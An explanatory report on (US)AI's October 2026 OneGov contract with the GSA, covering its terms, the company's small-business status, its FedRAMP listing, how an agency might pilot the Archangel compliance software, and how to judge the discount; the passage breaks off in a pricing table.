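# (US)AI's OneGov contract: the GSA's first direct agreement with a small business

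## What (US)AI and the GSA agreed in October 2026

(US)AI is a software company in North Bethesda, Maryland, that sells cybersecurity and automation products to government agencies. *(US)AI becomes GSA's first direct OneGov contract with a small business* (Konkel, 2026) reported on October 23 that the company had won a contract with the General Services Administration (GSA), the US agency that sets up contracts that other agencies can buy from. The contract is part of OneGov, the GSA's programme for negotiating technology prices for the whole federal government as a single customer. Until September 30, 2028, (US)AI will give government customers a discount on software licences and on pilots, which are short, limited purchases that let an agency test a product before buying it at scale.

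"Direct" means that the GSA contracts with the maker of the software. Most OneGov software reaches agencies through a reseller, a company that holds the government contract and sells other firms' products under it. The claim to be first applies only to small businesses, because the GSA had already made a direct deal with the AI search company Perplexity, announced in November 2025 (GSA, 2025).

### The terms

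The headline and summary of Konkel's article settle some of what a buyer would want to know and leave the rest open.

| Term | In Konkel's headline and summary |
|---|---|
| Seller | (US)AI, under a direct contract |
| Products | Software licences and pilots, with no list of products |
| Discount | "Significant", with no percentage |
| Buyers | "Government customers", with no further definition |
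| Start date | None |
| End date of the discount | September 30, 2028 |
| Contract number | None |

The GSA's public guide to buying AI, *Buy SI*, does not supply the missing details because it does not list (US)AI. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", a term some federal pages now use in place of "AI". The GSA last updated the guide on November 25, 2026, a month after the news about (US)AI. The guide gives prices, end dates and eligible buyers for the offers from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Perplexity and xAI. Little can be concluded from (US)AI's absence, because CORAS, a maker of AI software for planning and reporting, has had a OneGov offer since July 2026 and is not listed either. The guide refers readers to a separate OneGov list for the full range of offers.

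That list is GSA's *OneGov IT*. In late August 2026, two months too early to include (US)AI, it had 23 offers, each with a percentage, a price per agency or, in Amazon's case, up to $1 billion in credits. The GSA usually discloses such figures. Four days after the news about (US)AI, *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (Wilkinson, 2026) reported that agencies would get 40% off their metered use of Anthropic's Claude models, with no minimum purchase.

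Agency officials can probably get the missing terms fastest, because the GSA keeps a discount sheet that gives the latest details of each agreement and explains how to redeem it. Only government users who log in can download the sheet, so readers outside government have to ask the GSA or the company.

"Government customers" could mean federal agencies alone, or state, local and tribal governments as well. Of the 23 OneGov offers in August, 18 were for federal agencies only, while the security company Everfox gave state, local and tribal governments the same 50% discount as federal agencies. The renewed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic cover federal, state, local, tribal and territorial governments. State officials would need to check whether the (US)AI price applies to them.

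It is also unclear what a pilot consists of. An agency planning one would want to know whether it has a fixed length, a fixed price or a cap on users. The closest comparison is CORAS, whose OneGov offer includes optional 90-day trials and discounts of 40% and 80% on its two products.

The discount ends on September 30, 2028, the last day of the federal government's 2028 fiscal year, so an agency that can order from late October 2026 has nearly two full fiscal years to use it. The underlying contract may run longer than the discount.

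### The company behind the name

The company also writes its name as US AI, but its legal name is United Solutions, LLC, so a buyer who searches government records only for "US AI" may miss some of them. HigherGov's *United Solutions*, an entry in a commercial database of federal contractors, gives the founding date as June 25, 2003 and lists two entity numbers for the firm. Only one, UZMWPD3ENF18, has an active federal registration, which runs to April 10, 2027. The GSA's vendor entry, *United Solutions, LLC*, classes the firm as an original equipment manufacturer, the GSA's term for the maker of a product, and lists the same contact person as US AI's press releases.

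David Nguyen is the founder and chief executive. For much of its history, the firm did a broader range of work than it now advertises. Maryland Tech Council's *US AI*, a member listing, still describes "a progressive digital transformation company" and promotes bubblee, an online showcase for local entrepreneurs. HigherGov's profile also lists blockchain, health IT and mobile applications. In August 2025 the company hired Jamie Holcombe as a vice president, according to GW Engineering (2025), Holcombe's former engineering school. Holcombe had been chief information officer of the US Patent and Trademark Office for six and a half years, and so knows federal technology buying from the customer's side.

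(US)AI's current product line is the Intelligent Computing Platform. *Intelligent Computing Platform*, a product brief from the reseller Carahsoft, lists five components: Archangel, Atom, Foresight, Foundation and Genesis. Archangel, the flagship, tracks whether an agency's systems comply with federal security rules and where they are exposed. Konkel's summary describes the firm as known for the platform, so the discount probably applies to it, but the summary does not tie the discount to any one component. An agency that wants Archangel should get written confirmation that the OneGov price covers it.

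Before October, federal agencies could already buy (US)AI's software through an intermediary. In June 2026 the company appointed Carahsoft, a large Virginia distributor of technology to governments, as its public sector distributor. According to their joint announcement (Carahsoft, 2026), the software was available through Carahsoft's resellers and five contracts, including one that NASA runs for the whole government, one for Army software purchases, and several for state and local buyers. The five did not include the GSA's own catalogue of contracts. The October contract gives agencies a second way to buy, with (US)AI itself as the contractor.

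The company's name is easily confused with USAi, spelled with a small "i", which is the GSA's own AI platform for federal staff and has nothing to do with the company's software. When the GSA launched the platform, agencies could try out generative AI on it for free, but they now pay a platform fee plus the cost of what they use. According to USAi's site, staff can chat with models from several companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, through one interface. The GSA's guide to buying AI lists USAi in the first row of its table, so searching that page for "USAi" leads to the government platform. The quickest way to tell the two apart online is by domain, which ends in .gov for the platform and .io for the company.

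### The GSA's catalogue and the case for OneGov

The GSA manages federal buildings and does much of the government's shared purchasing. It buys mainly through the Multiple Award Schedule, a standing catalogue of contracts with many companies. A company first negotiates a Schedule contract with the GSA that sets which products it may sell, their prices and the general terms. Eligible agencies can then order under that contract without renegotiating the basics, though they may still bargain for a lower price and must follow federal ordering rules. No agency has to buy anything, so the company earns revenue only when agencies place orders.

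All 23 OneGov offers in the August list were made through the Schedule, so the (US)AI contract probably was too. Konkel's headline and summary do not name the contract vehicle.

Under the Schedule, agencies bought the same software separately and often paid different prices for it, even though the federal government spends more than $100 billion a year on information technology. According to Nextgov/FCW's *OneGov deals helping expand agencies’ AI adoption, GSA official says* (2026), the GSA launched OneGov in April 2025 to get lower rates by treating the government as one customer. That same month, President Trump issued an executive order on cost-effective commercial purchasing, and Potomac Officers Club's *OneGov Has Surpassed $1.4B in AI Savings* presents the programme as part of that policy.

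The GSA negotiates a price and terms with a supplier once, and every eligible agency can start from that price. Agencies still place their own orders. So far the offers cover only software, although the GSA plans to expand beyond that.

### Manufacturers, resellers and small firms

OneGov's other aim is to change who holds the contract. The GSA calls the company that makes a product the manufacturer, even when the product is software. A reseller holds a government contract and sells the manufacturer's product through it. The agency orders from the reseller and pays it, and the reseller takes its margin and passes the order on. The manufacturer may have no contract with the government.

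For example, Google and the GSA agreed a OneGov price of 47 cents per agency for a year of Google's AI service for government, but Carahsoft's *Transforming Federal AI Adoption* directs agencies to buy it using a Schedule contract number and a product code. The GSA's guide likewise directs buyers of the Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI offers to a reseller. Of the big AI companies in the guide, only Perplexity has a link to the GSA's online store instead.

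The GSA complains that resellers add a markup and make it less clear who is responsible when a product fails or has a security flaw, because the company that can fix the product is not the one that answers to the government. Direct contracts are meant to solve both problems. But resellers also install and connect systems, arrange financing, supply staff with security clearances and handle federal compliance paperwork, and the GSA has said repeatedly that it does not want to drive them out. A manufacturer that contracts directly has to do those jobs itself or pay someone else to, which is harder for a small company than for Microsoft.

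In its answers to industry questions, the GSA mostly expects large manufacturers to hold OneGov contracts and bring in small businesses as subcontractors, integrators and resellers. (US)AI's modest software deal is notable because a small business both makes the product and holds the contract.

### Offers with an end date

Most of OneGov so far consists of limited-time discounts open to all eligible agencies. A supplier begins by sending the GSA a list of its products and a proposed discount, according to GSA's *End of Year OneGov Update* (2025). Warren Blankenship, a GSA contracting official, has described these offers as the programme's second phase. In the third, the GSA wants manufacturers to hold their own Schedule contracts, with longer agreements. The (US)AI deal has features of both phases, since the contract is direct but the discount still expires.

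Vendors handle the expiry of their OneGov prices differently. Google's 47-cent price was due to end on September 30, 2026, but Google extended it to mid-November. *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini* (Will, 2026) reports a second extension, to February 28, 2027. OpenAI first charged a dollar per agency, and Anthropic a dollar per user. Both companies have since replaced the flat fee with a discount on use, measured in tokens, the small units of text that their models process. GSA announced OpenAI's version, at 50% off, in September 2026 and called metered access "the next logical step" for agencies that now use AI in regular operations. An agency that budgeted for the one-dollar price now has a bill that rises with every query. Wilkinson describes agencies struggling with this dependence on promotional prices.

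In late August, OneGov had 23 offers from 21 companies (Google had three), including one from the file-storage company Box that had expired but was still listed. In September the GSA put the programme's total savings at nearly $1.7 billion, of which $1.4 billion came from AI tools for about 3.5 million federal employees. Agencies had placed only a little over 120 orders for AI products through OneGov by May 2026, but a single order can cover a whole department, so one large customer could matter more to (US)AI than a long list of eligible ones.

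## Is it the first direct OneGov contract with a small business?

(US)AI's contract is probably the first, but in a narrow sense. There is good evidence that (US)AI is small and that it sells to agencies under its own GSA contract. It is less certain that it was the first small company to do so under OneGov, because two earlier suppliers, CORAS and Perplexity, might also qualify.

The claim comes from the headline of Konkel's article, and neither the GSA nor the company seems to have published its own announcement. The lack of an announcement is little reason to doubt the claim, because according to Potomac Officers Club, the GSA also added Everfox and the identity-checking company ID.me to its OneGov list without formally announcing either deal.

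### What "direct" means

The maker of the software sets the discount in either case, but the company that holds the contract has different duties.

| | Direct contract | Reseller's contract |
|---|---|---|
| Signs the contract with the GSA | The maker | The reseller |
| Takes the agency's order and sends the invoice | The maker, or a dealer acting for it | The reseller |
| Answers to the government for price and delivery | The maker | The reseller |
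| Repairs the software | The maker | The maker, usually at the reseller's request |

The difference matters most when the software fails. An agency that bought through a reseller normally has a contractual claim against the reseller, while an agency with a direct contract can make a claim against the software's maker.

A direct contract can still involve other companies. The Schedule's standard billing terms have long let a contract holder authorise dealers to invoice agencies and collect payment on its behalf. GSA also expects makers to keep using resellers for much of the work around a sale, with the maker responsible for the result. An agency that receives a dealer's quote should therefore check whose contract number is on it.

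The GSA uses the word "direct" loosely. It advertises direct relationships with manufacturers on its OneGov page, but also tells agencies that they can access the agreements through resellers. It explains that many early offers go through resellers while agencies and suppliers adjust. Everfox's discount, for example, is available through the reseller Govplace. A "direct" deal may mean only that the GSA negotiated with the manufacturer.

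### (US)AI's two sales routes

(US)AI was selling directly to at least one agency before it joined OneGov. HigherGov's order record *19AQMM22A0245-19AQMM25F7312* shows that in September 2025 the State Department bought Archangel, a compliance and security product, from (US)AI under its legal name, United Solutions. The one-year order was worth up to $4.4 million and was for the "high side", meaning classified networks.

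State placed the order under GS35F002DA, a Schedule contract that United Solutions itself held. The order was also part of a blanket purchase agreement, a standing arrangement for repeat purchases, whose number dates it to fiscal year 2022. The company has therefore had a direct contract with the GSA since at least 2022, about three years before OneGov began.

(US)AI already held a GSA contract, GS35F002DA, so the October news is less of a change than the headline suggests. The GSA may have added a temporary discount to that contract or signed a new one. The contract number on a OneGov quote would show which. An agency that already buys under GS35F002DA should ask whether its next order gets the lower price.

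The second route is through the distributor Carahsoft, whose June 2026 agreement with (US)AI covers NASA's SEWP V, the Army's ITES-SW2 and three contracts that mainly serve state and local bodies: NASPO ValuePoint, TIPS and OMNIA Partners. Their announcement does not list Carahsoft's own GSA Schedule contract, which Carahsoft uses to sell many other companies' products. Neither company has explained why. One plausible reason is that (US)AI already had a Schedule contract and wanted to keep those sales for itself.

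Both routes are probably still open. A direct GSA contract does not stop a company from using a distributor on other contracts. The two companies were still promoting the software together in July 2026, when Carahsoft's *Leading America’s Intelligent Computing Revolution* advertised a joint online event. There is no later evidence either way. An agency that prefers SEWP V should also confirm that the contract still accepts new orders, because NASA awarded it in 2015 for ten years and has since kept it going with extensions.

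Federal agencies have targets for the share of contract money that goes to small firms. An order placed with (US)AI can count towards an agency's target, but an order for the same software placed with Carahsoft, a large company, does not.

### Whether (US)AI is small

"Small business" is a legal status, and the Small Business Administration (SBA) sets the limits. According to *What SBA's New Size Standards Could Mean for Small Businesses*, an explainer from the think tank CSIS, a small business must be independently owned and operated, not dominate its field, and fall below a threshold for its industry. The status lets a firm compete for contracts that agencies reserve for small companies.

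The threshold depends on the industry code the contracting officer assigns to a purchase, so a company can be small for one contract but not for another. Three codes are relevant to (US)AI.

| Code | Industry | Limit on average annual receipts | Connection to (US)AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 513210 | Software publishers | $47 million | One of its registered codes, and the closest match for software licences |
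| 518210 | Computing infrastructure, data processing and web hosting | $40 million | Its main registered code |
| 541519 | Other computer-related services | $34 million | The code on State's Archangel order |

The company is also registered for custom programming and computer systems design, which have the same $34 million limit. SBA's *Small Business Size Standards* (2022) set these limits by raising the dollar thresholds for inflation, and SBA later made them final without change. Code 541519 also has an exception for resellers that combine equipment or software with services, which qualify if they have no more than 150 employees, whatever their receipts.

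A company's receipts are its revenue, not its profit. The company uses its tax returns to average its receipts over its last five completed fiscal years. It must include the receipts of its affiliates, which are companies it controls, companies that control it, and companies that share an owner with it. A company less than five years old uses its average annual receipts for the time it has been in business.

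(US)AI is very likely below all three limits. Sweetspot, a commercial directory of federal contractors, puts the company's federal awards at just under $60 million, including $39.6 million from the State Department. To exceed even the $34 million limit, the company would need more than $170 million in receipts over five years. Even if it had received all its recorded federal awards in that period, it would need another $110 million from other customers. Award totals don't match revenue exactly, but they are unlikely to be off by that much.

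Government records also classify the company as small. The State Department reserved the Archangel order entirely for small businesses and recorded United Solutions as one. The National Institutes of Health lists the company as small on a technology contract that the institutes run for other agencies. HigherGov reports only that the company has under 500 employees, which does not show whether it qualifies as small, because the three main size limits depend on receipts.

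Records conflict on whether United Solutions is still in 8(a), a separate SBA programme for small firms whose owners are socially and economically disadvantaged. HigherGov lists the company as having completed the programme on October 26, 2022. Sweetspot still tags it as a participant, as does the National Institutes of Health, though the contracts in the NIH listing appear from their numbers to date from 2019 and 2020. HigherGov's exact date is more convincing than an undated tag. Leaving 8(a) does not make a company large, but an agency should check with the SBA before planning an 8(a) purchase from (US)AI.

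#### How the government checks a company's size

The government mostly relies on companies to certify their own size. A firm does this in SAM.gov, the government's register of contractors, and again when it makes an offer for a contract. On a long contract, it generally keeps its small-business status until it has to recertify, which happens before the end of the fifth year, before each later extension and after a merger or sale. A growing company can therefore remain officially small for some time after its receipts pass the limit.

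A competitor that doubts the winner is a small business can file a protest with the contracting officer, normally within five business days of learning who won. The officer sends the protest to an SBA office, which examines the company's finances and ownership and makes a decision that either side can appeal. Contracting officers and the SBA can also start a challenge themselves, without the five-day limit.

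Rivals have little occasion to challenge a OneGov supplier's size, because the Schedule is open to any company that qualifies and nobody loses a competition when the GSA signs another contract. A protest is more likely when an agency reserves an order for small firms and asks bidders to certify their size again. Even then, a protest requires a losing bidder, and United Solutions was the only bidder for State's Archangel order. The absence of a known challenge is therefore weak evidence of the company's size. Its SAM.gov registration is more useful because it shows whether the firm has certified itself as small under each code.

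#### The proposed new limits

The SBA has proposed raising its size limits enough to substantially change what counts as a small business. According to Mayer Brown's *SBA Proposes Major Overhaul of Small Business Size Standards for Federal Contracts* (2026), the limit for software publishers would change from $47 million in receipts to 3,600 employees. Box, a publicly traded OneGov supplier, had about 2,800 employees in early 2025 and could qualify as small under the new limit. The proposal would not lower any existing limit (Holland & Knight, 2026), but it would end all 18 special exceptions for federal contracting, including the 150-employee rule for technology resellers.

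The proposal is unlikely to have affected (US)AI's small-business status in October. Schwabe's *SBA Proposed Size Standards* (2026) gives September 21, 2026 as the deadline for public comments, a month before the contract was reported. The SBA would normally need much longer than that to finish a rule replacing nearly 1,000 standards.

### Whether it was first

Small businesses hold most Schedule contracts, and (US)AI sold its software through the Schedule before OneGov existed. At most, the October contract is the first OneGov contract with a small business that both makes the product and holds the GSA contract.

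The GSA's August list of 21 companies is the best starting point for checking this, though it does not give their sizes and rarely names the contract holder. Most of them, such as Microsoft, Adobe and SAP, are far too large to qualify as small businesses. Everfox, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI sell through resellers. That leaves ID.me, Perplexity and CORAS to examine more closely.

Of these companies, ID.me is the least likely to undermine the claim. The GSA calls its agreement with ID.me a "direct OEM partnership" but does not say whether ID.me holds the Schedule contract. The company checks identities for large federal agencies and has well over 100 million registered users, so its receipts are probably above the small-business limit.

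In November 2025, GSA announced a "first-of-its-kind direct OneGov agreement" with Perplexity, with the product available from the company itself through the Schedule. Later in the announcement, GSA narrowed the claim to a first among "frontier AI platforms", perhaps because ID.me or another supplier already had a direct arrangement.

Perplexity may have qualified as a small business when it made its offer to the GSA, even though investors valued it in the billions of dollars. The SBA's test uses average receipts, not market value. Perplexity was founded in 2022, so its average in 2025 would have included early years with very few sales and could have been below the $47 million limit for software publishers. If it certified itself as small, (US)AI was not the first small business with a direct OneGov contract.

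CORAS is the other serious candidate, because its OneGov agreement came three months before (US)AI's. GSA's announcement of that agreement did not mention the company's size or who held the Schedule contract. Washington Technology's *GSA strikes new OneGov deal with CORAS* also omits both details, but it reports that GSA and OneGov suppliers were still discussing whether the suppliers would become direct Schedule contractors. This makes it somewhat more likely that CORAS's agreement went through a reseller. If CORAS is a small business and holds its own Schedule contract, (US)AI's agreement was not the first.

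The list dates from late August, so the GSA could also have signed another small company between then and October 23. This is less of a worry than the two known candidates because, if the GSA was the source of the claim, it presumably knew about its own recent deals.

Anyone who needs a firm answer can look up CORAS and Perplexity in GSA eLibrary, the agency's free public directory of Schedule contracts, which shows whether a company has a contract in its own name and whether the GSA records it as small. For an older contract, the date the company certified its size also matters, because its current status may differ from the one it had when it joined OneGov.

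## Finding out whether the software works

No agency, auditor or outside tester appears to have published results showing how well (US)AI's software works. Public records show that the State Department has bought it and that the company is listed in the government's security programme for cloud services. An agency that wants to know how many real problems the software finds, and how many false ones it reports, will have to run its own test.

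### What Archangel does

Carahsoft describes the five components of (US)AI's Intelligent Computing Platform collectively as a mix of cloud infrastructure, cyber defence and business automation, but does not explain what each one does. Only Archangel, the main product, is described in enough detail to evaluate.

Archangel combines two kinds of security software. Governance, risk and compliance software records which security controls an agency must have and the evidence that they are in place. A control is a safeguard, such as locking an account after several wrong passwords. Continuous diagnostics and mitigation software monitors computers and accounts for weaknesses and helps staff fix them. When an agency runs the two separately, the compliance record can show a control as working long after it has failed. A combined product could correct the record as soon as the monitoring data changes.

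Continuous Diagnostics and Mitigation is also the name of a federal programme that supplies agencies with monitoring tools. Carahsoft and (US)AI use the term for one of Archangel's functions but do not claim that the product is part of the programme. An agency that reports to the programme's dashboard should ask whether Archangel can supply the data.

Carahsoft's *US AI Solutions for the Public Sector* divides Archangel into four modules:

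- Exposure AI tags security text with the controls it relates to.
- Guardian AI scores how effective the agency's controls are and suggests improvements.
- Creator AI drafts implementation statements, the written accounts of how an agency meets each control.
- Threat AI searches system logs for the entries that most need attention.

### One control, by hand and with Archangel

Federal agencies take their controls from a catalogue kept by the National Institute of Standards and Technology. One control, AC-2(3), requires an agency to disable the accounts of people who have left within a period the agency sets, such as one day.

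In a manual audit, a security officer writes the implementation statement. It might explain that the personnel office tells the help desk about each departure and the help desk disables the account. Months later, an assessor asks for a list of recent departures and a list of active accounts, picks perhaps 25 names and compares the dates. If one account stayed open for three weeks after the person left, the assessor records a finding, the agency adds it to a plan with an owner and a deadline, and the help desk closes the account.

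The assessor checks only the departures in the sample, and an account left open the day after the audit may stay open until the next one. Staff also skip checks. At the State Department, security officers audited only 16 of 265 workstations between August 2018 and July 2019, according to an inspector general's report covered by Executive Gov.

Carahsoft does not publish an example of Archangel handling a control from start to finish. The right-hand column below applies the company's general descriptions to this control.

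| Step | Manual audit | Archangel, as described |
|---|---|---|
| Match evidence to the rule | The officer decides which records matter | Exposure AI tags the records |
| Explain how the agency complies | The officer writes a statement | Creator AI drafts the statement |
| Test whether accounts are closed | The assessor compares a sample of names | Unclear |
| Judge the control | The assessor records a pass or a finding | Guardian AI gives a score and suggests a fix |
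| Look for misuse | An analyst searches the logs | Threat AI could pick out a login by someone who has left |
| Fix the problem | The help desk closes the account | Archangel recommends an action and may change settings itself |

The third step matters most, and the public descriptions cover it least. A short script without AI could compare a list of departures with a list of accounts every night for every employee, if it had current data from both systems. Much of Archangel's value for a control like this would therefore come from its connections to an agency's systems. A buyer should ask the company to demonstrate the third step with a real account.

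Automatic drafting also creates a risk that Creator AI will write a convincing statement about a control that does not work. Guardian AI could give that control a high score if it scores documents instead of live settings. A simple check is to leave a departed employee's test account open, give Archangel a well-written statement that all such accounts are closed, and see whether the score reflects the account or the statement.

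### Which claims a buyer can test

The company describes its software most plainly in a trademark filing from March 2024. According to *US AI Trademark*, the name covers software that continuously assesses, monitors and authorises systems, watches device logs, and predicts vulnerabilities and breaches. The filing shows what the company intended to sell but provides no evidence of how well the software works.

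The sales material is less specific. US AI's *Archangel*, a product summary, promises "self-healing infrastructure" and "codeless AI". Carahsoft calls the product "a sentient cybersecurity system" when it runs with AI agents (programs that carry out a series of steps on their own). Nothing in the material supports the word "sentient", but most of the other phrases probably refer to real functions, which a buyer can ask to see.

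| Phrase | Likely function | What to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| "Self-healing" | Restarts or resets parts of a system automatically | A list of the faults it repairs, and a way to undo each repair |
| "Codeless" | Lets staff set up tasks without programming | Time for the agency's own staff to set up one control unaided |
| "Anticipates threats before they materialize" | Ranks log entries by risk | A run on old logs, to see whether it flags incidents the agency already knows about |
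| "Replaces manual audits" | Collects evidence and drafts documents | A list of the audit steps it removes, for the agency's auditors to accept or reject |

The claim about audits could mislead a budget officer. Federal law requires an independent evaluation of every agency's security programme each year, whatever software the agency uses. Archangel might help an agency prepare for that evaluation more quickly, but the agency still has to pay for the evaluation itself.

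Press coverage adds little evidence. ExecutiveBiz's *US AI Taps Carahsoft to Distribute Intelligent Computing Platform to Government* repeats the claims in the companies' June announcement and reports no tests.

### What the State Department's purchase shows

State's 2025 order for Archangel is the clearest public sign that an agency uses the product. The order shows that State was willing to pay for the software, but there is no public data on how many weaknesses the software found or how many hours it saved.

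The order may have paid for people as well as software. HigherGov estimates that it supported an average of 27 full-time workers, and State filed it under DF01, a federal purchasing code for IT management labour. If (US)AI's staff ran Archangel for State, an agency that buys only licences could get worse results, or need to hire people to match State's.

The order was due to end on September 28, 2026. No extension is recorded, but HigherGov's entry dates from the week the order was placed, so it does not show whether State bought more. A second order would be a modest sign that State was satisfied. An agency considering Archangel should ask (US)AI for a contact at State, then ask that person how many people run the product, which controls it checks, and what share of its findings turn out to be real. State may not be able to answer everything, because the order was for classified networks.

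### Checking the FedRAMP High claim

The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) is the government's shared security review for cloud services. Carahsoft's *FedRAMP Buyer's Guide for Cloud Service Providers* (2025) describes it as mandatory for companies that sell cloud services to federal agencies. Usually, an outside assessor examines the service, one agency reviews the results and approves the service for its own use, and other agencies can then reuse the security documents.

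The High level is for systems where a breach could do severe or catastrophic harm, for example to law enforcement or emergency services. It requires about 400 controls, compared with a little over 300 at the moderate level. The review covers how well a service protects the government's data, so a product could pass it and still miss half of an agency's open accounts.

An official can check (US)AI's claim in four steps.

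1. Find the listing. FedRAMP's public Marketplace listed a product called "US AI" in May 2026, under the company's legal name, United Solutions. The GSA's own USAi platform runs in a cloud approved only at the moderate level, according to FHFA's *Privacy Impact Assessment (PIA)* (2026), from the federal regulator of housing finance.

2. Check the status and level. The Marketplace's overview did not show the level, so the buyer has to open the product's own page. FedRAMP now uses the word "certified", and High appears there as "Class D (High)". "FedRAMP Ready" and "In Process" both mean that the service has not finished the review.

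3. Check that the listing covers Archangel. Carahsoft describes Archangel as built in (US)AI's FedRAMP High platform, which could mean that the assessor examined Archangel or only the platform underneath it. The answer is in the system security plan, which draws a boundary around everything the assessor examined. A buyer should look there for Archangel by name, for each of the four modules, and for any outside AI model that receives the agency's data.

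4. Get the agency's own approval. A FedRAMP listing does not authorise any particular agency to use a service. An official at the buying agency has to review the documents, accept the remaining risk and sign an authority to operate. The agency also has to secure its side of the service, including user accounts and connections to its own systems. CDAO's *Pathway to AI Readiness*, a checklist from the Defense Department's AI office, prompts organisations to identify this official as part of planning for security risks.

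The May listing showed five authorizations and four reuses for "US AI". FedRAMP counts both first approvals and reuses as authorizations, so one agency office probably approved the service and four others later relied on the same documents. CORAS had three authorizations, and the large software company ServiceNow had 97. Five is respectable for a small firm, and it suggests that State is not the only customer. But the approvals cover the whole "US AI" listing, so some of those offices may use other parts of the platform.

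FedRAMP High is also easy to confuse with the classified "high side" in State's order. FedRAMP covers only unclassified information, so State's purchase is not evidence that Archangel has FedRAMP High status, and the FedRAMP listing does not authorize Archangel for classified work.

### Running a pilot

An agency that pilots Archangel will probably have to set its own performance standards. Smith (2026) reports in *GSA Is Reworking How New Tech Reaches Federal Agencies* that the GSA now tries out new tools before passing the results to standards bodies, so a new kind of product can reach agencies before anyone has agreed how well it should perform.

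1. Measure the current work. Before installing anything, the agency should record how many controls its staff check, how long the checks take, how many failures they find and how long those failures stay open. The State Department (2024) had figures like these for an AI pilot on public records requests. It knew that a request took 190 days on average, that more than 20,000 cases were pending and that 267 full-time staff worked on them. Without such a baseline, nobody can tell whether the software has improved anything.

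2. Choose a small scope. One or two unclassified systems and a few dozen controls are enough to start with. Some should be controls that software can check directly, such as account closures and missing security updates, and others should depend on documents, such as staff training. State's records pilot also began small, with a first phase to find suitable uses and a second to try out models on them.

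3. Limit access to data. Archangel should begin with permission to read a named set of logs and records, and no permission to change anything. The authority to operate has to come before it receives real data. The contract also needs to cover what the company may do with that data.

4. Have a person approve every action. The companies' announcement describes Archangel as both recommending actions and "dynamically optimizing defensive posture", which suggests that it can change settings. During a pilot it should only recommend. A departed employee's account may still run a nightly payroll job, for instance, and software that closed the account on its own would stop the payroll. A log of the recommendations that staff reject, with reasons, will later show which actions are safe to automate.

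5. Set the pass marks in advance. The main measures are the share of real failures found, the share of reported failures that are real, and total staff hours, including time spent checking the software's output. Serious failures need a separate mark, because an average can hide them.

6. Write a stopping rule. The agency should end the pilot early if Archangel changes a setting without approval, sends data outside the approved boundary, or takes more staff time than the old method for a month after setup.

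7. Decide on a fixed date. One named official should choose between buying, extending the test and stopping. The decision will also depend on what the pilot and the full licence cost. Agreeing on the date at the start makes it less likely that a pilot will turn into a permanent purchase because nobody ended it.

In the fairest comparison, staff and Archangel check the same controls without access to each other's results, and an independent assessor then works out which failures were real. The agency can also plant a few failures on test systems without telling the company. If time allows, it can run a competing product on the same data, such as Telos's compliance product Xacta. Xacta also has FedRAMP High authorization, according to the AWS Public Sector Blog.

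### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. An agency runs 400 checks, each of one control on one system. The independent assessor examines all 400 and finds 50 real failures. Following up a reported failure takes two hours, whether or not it is real.

| Invented result | Staff | Archangel |
|---|---|---|
| Failures reported | 45 | 80 |
| Real failures found | 35 | 45 |
| Real failures missed | 15 | 5 |
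| False findings | 10 | 35 |
| Hours checking evidence | 600 | 200 |
| Hours following up reports | 90 | 160 |
| Hours maintaining data connections | 0 | 60 |
| Total hours | 690 | 420 |

Suppose the agency had required Archangel to find at least 85% of real failures, be right in at least half of its reports, save at least a quarter of staff hours and miss no serious failure. It found 90% of the failures, 56% of its reports were right, and it saved 39% of the hours, so it meets the first three requirements.

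The fourth depends on what the five missed failures were. Archangel passes if they were all late training records, but fails if one was a former administrator's account that still had full access to the network, even though it did better than staff on average. If it fails, the agency should find out why Archangel missed the account and test it again before buying.

A single accuracy figure would be misleading here. Staff got 375 of the 400 checks right (94%), and Archangel got 360 right (90%). Staff scored higher, despite missing three times as many real failures, because they rarely reported a failure where there was none. A program that never reported any failures would score almost 88%. If the company quotes an accuracy figure, a buyer should ask how many failures were missed and how many were falsely reported.

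Staff spent 70 hours following up the 35 false findings in this example. Another 135 would eliminate the saving of 270 hours, and staff who see too many false reports may start to ignore the real ones. The table also leaves out setup time. If connecting Archangel to the agency's systems took 400 hours, the agency would not save time overall until the second round of checks.

The number of real failures limits how much the agency can learn. With 45 of 50 failures found, Archangel's true success rate on similar systems is probably between 79% and 96%. With nine of ten found, the measured rate would still be 90%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 60% to 98%. If the agency expects only a few real failures, it should test more systems or plant more failures.

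### How long a pilot should last

CORAS offers an optional 90-day trial, and an agency could ask (US)AI for one of the same length. Bennet (2026) describes CORAS's product, Gary, as an agentic AI platform in *GSA, CORAS Ink OneGov Deal to Widen Federal AI Access*.

Ninety days may suit CORAS better than (US)AI. A manager using planning and reporting software can often tell within weeks whether a report is correct and useful. Security software has to be tested against failures, which may be rare. In 90 days, an agency would see about three monthly checks, one quarterly check and possibly no yearly check.

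Setup could use up much of that time. If the agency needs six weeks to sign the authority to operate and connect its systems, only about seven weeks remain for testing. It should ask (US)AI to count the time from when Archangel first receives live data. The agency can also use planted failures and old logs to test yearly controls without waiting a year.

### Learning from other agencies' purchases

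An agency considering Archangel would benefit from other buyers' experience, but agencies often don't record it. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed 13 AI purchases at the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs and at the GSA. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) found that none of the four agencies was systematically collecting lessons from its purchases.

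The White House budget office had told agencies in April 2025 to share what they learned about buying AI, through an online repository that the GSA was to develop. Officials at all four agencies told GAO that they were not prepared to do so, because their policies did not require them to collect the lessons. GAO concluded that agencies were therefore missing chances to reuse good contract terms, such as those on data rights and testing, and to avoid one another's mistakes. It recommended that each agency change its policy, and all four agreed.

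GAO chose the 13 purchases to cover a range of cases, so they may not be typical of federal AI buying. It did not review the State Department, which may have kept careful notes on Archangel. Still, a buyer should not expect to find those notes in a shared repository, and will probably learn more by calling the office that placed the order. An agency that runs its own pilot can help the next buyer by filing its pass marks, counts of missed and false findings, and reasons for buying or stopping.

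## Judging the discount

Konkel reported a "significant" discount, which could mean 15% or 70%. To judge it, an agency needs to know the percentage, the price the company is discounting, and what the company will charge after September 30, 2028.

### Which price the percentage comes off

A software company can charge several prices for the same licence. The list price is what it quotes to any commercial customer, though large customers often pay less. The Schedule price is what it has already negotiated with the GSA. An agency that bargained on an earlier order may pay less than either.

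Suppose a licence has a list price of $400,000 a year and a Schedule price of $340,000, and an agency already pays $280,000. An offer of "40% off" could then mean an annual bill of $240,000, $204,000 or $168,000, depending on which price the discount applies to.

| Base of the 40% discount | New yearly price | Saving on the current bill |
|---|---|---|
| List price ($400,000) | $240,000 | $40,000 (14%) |
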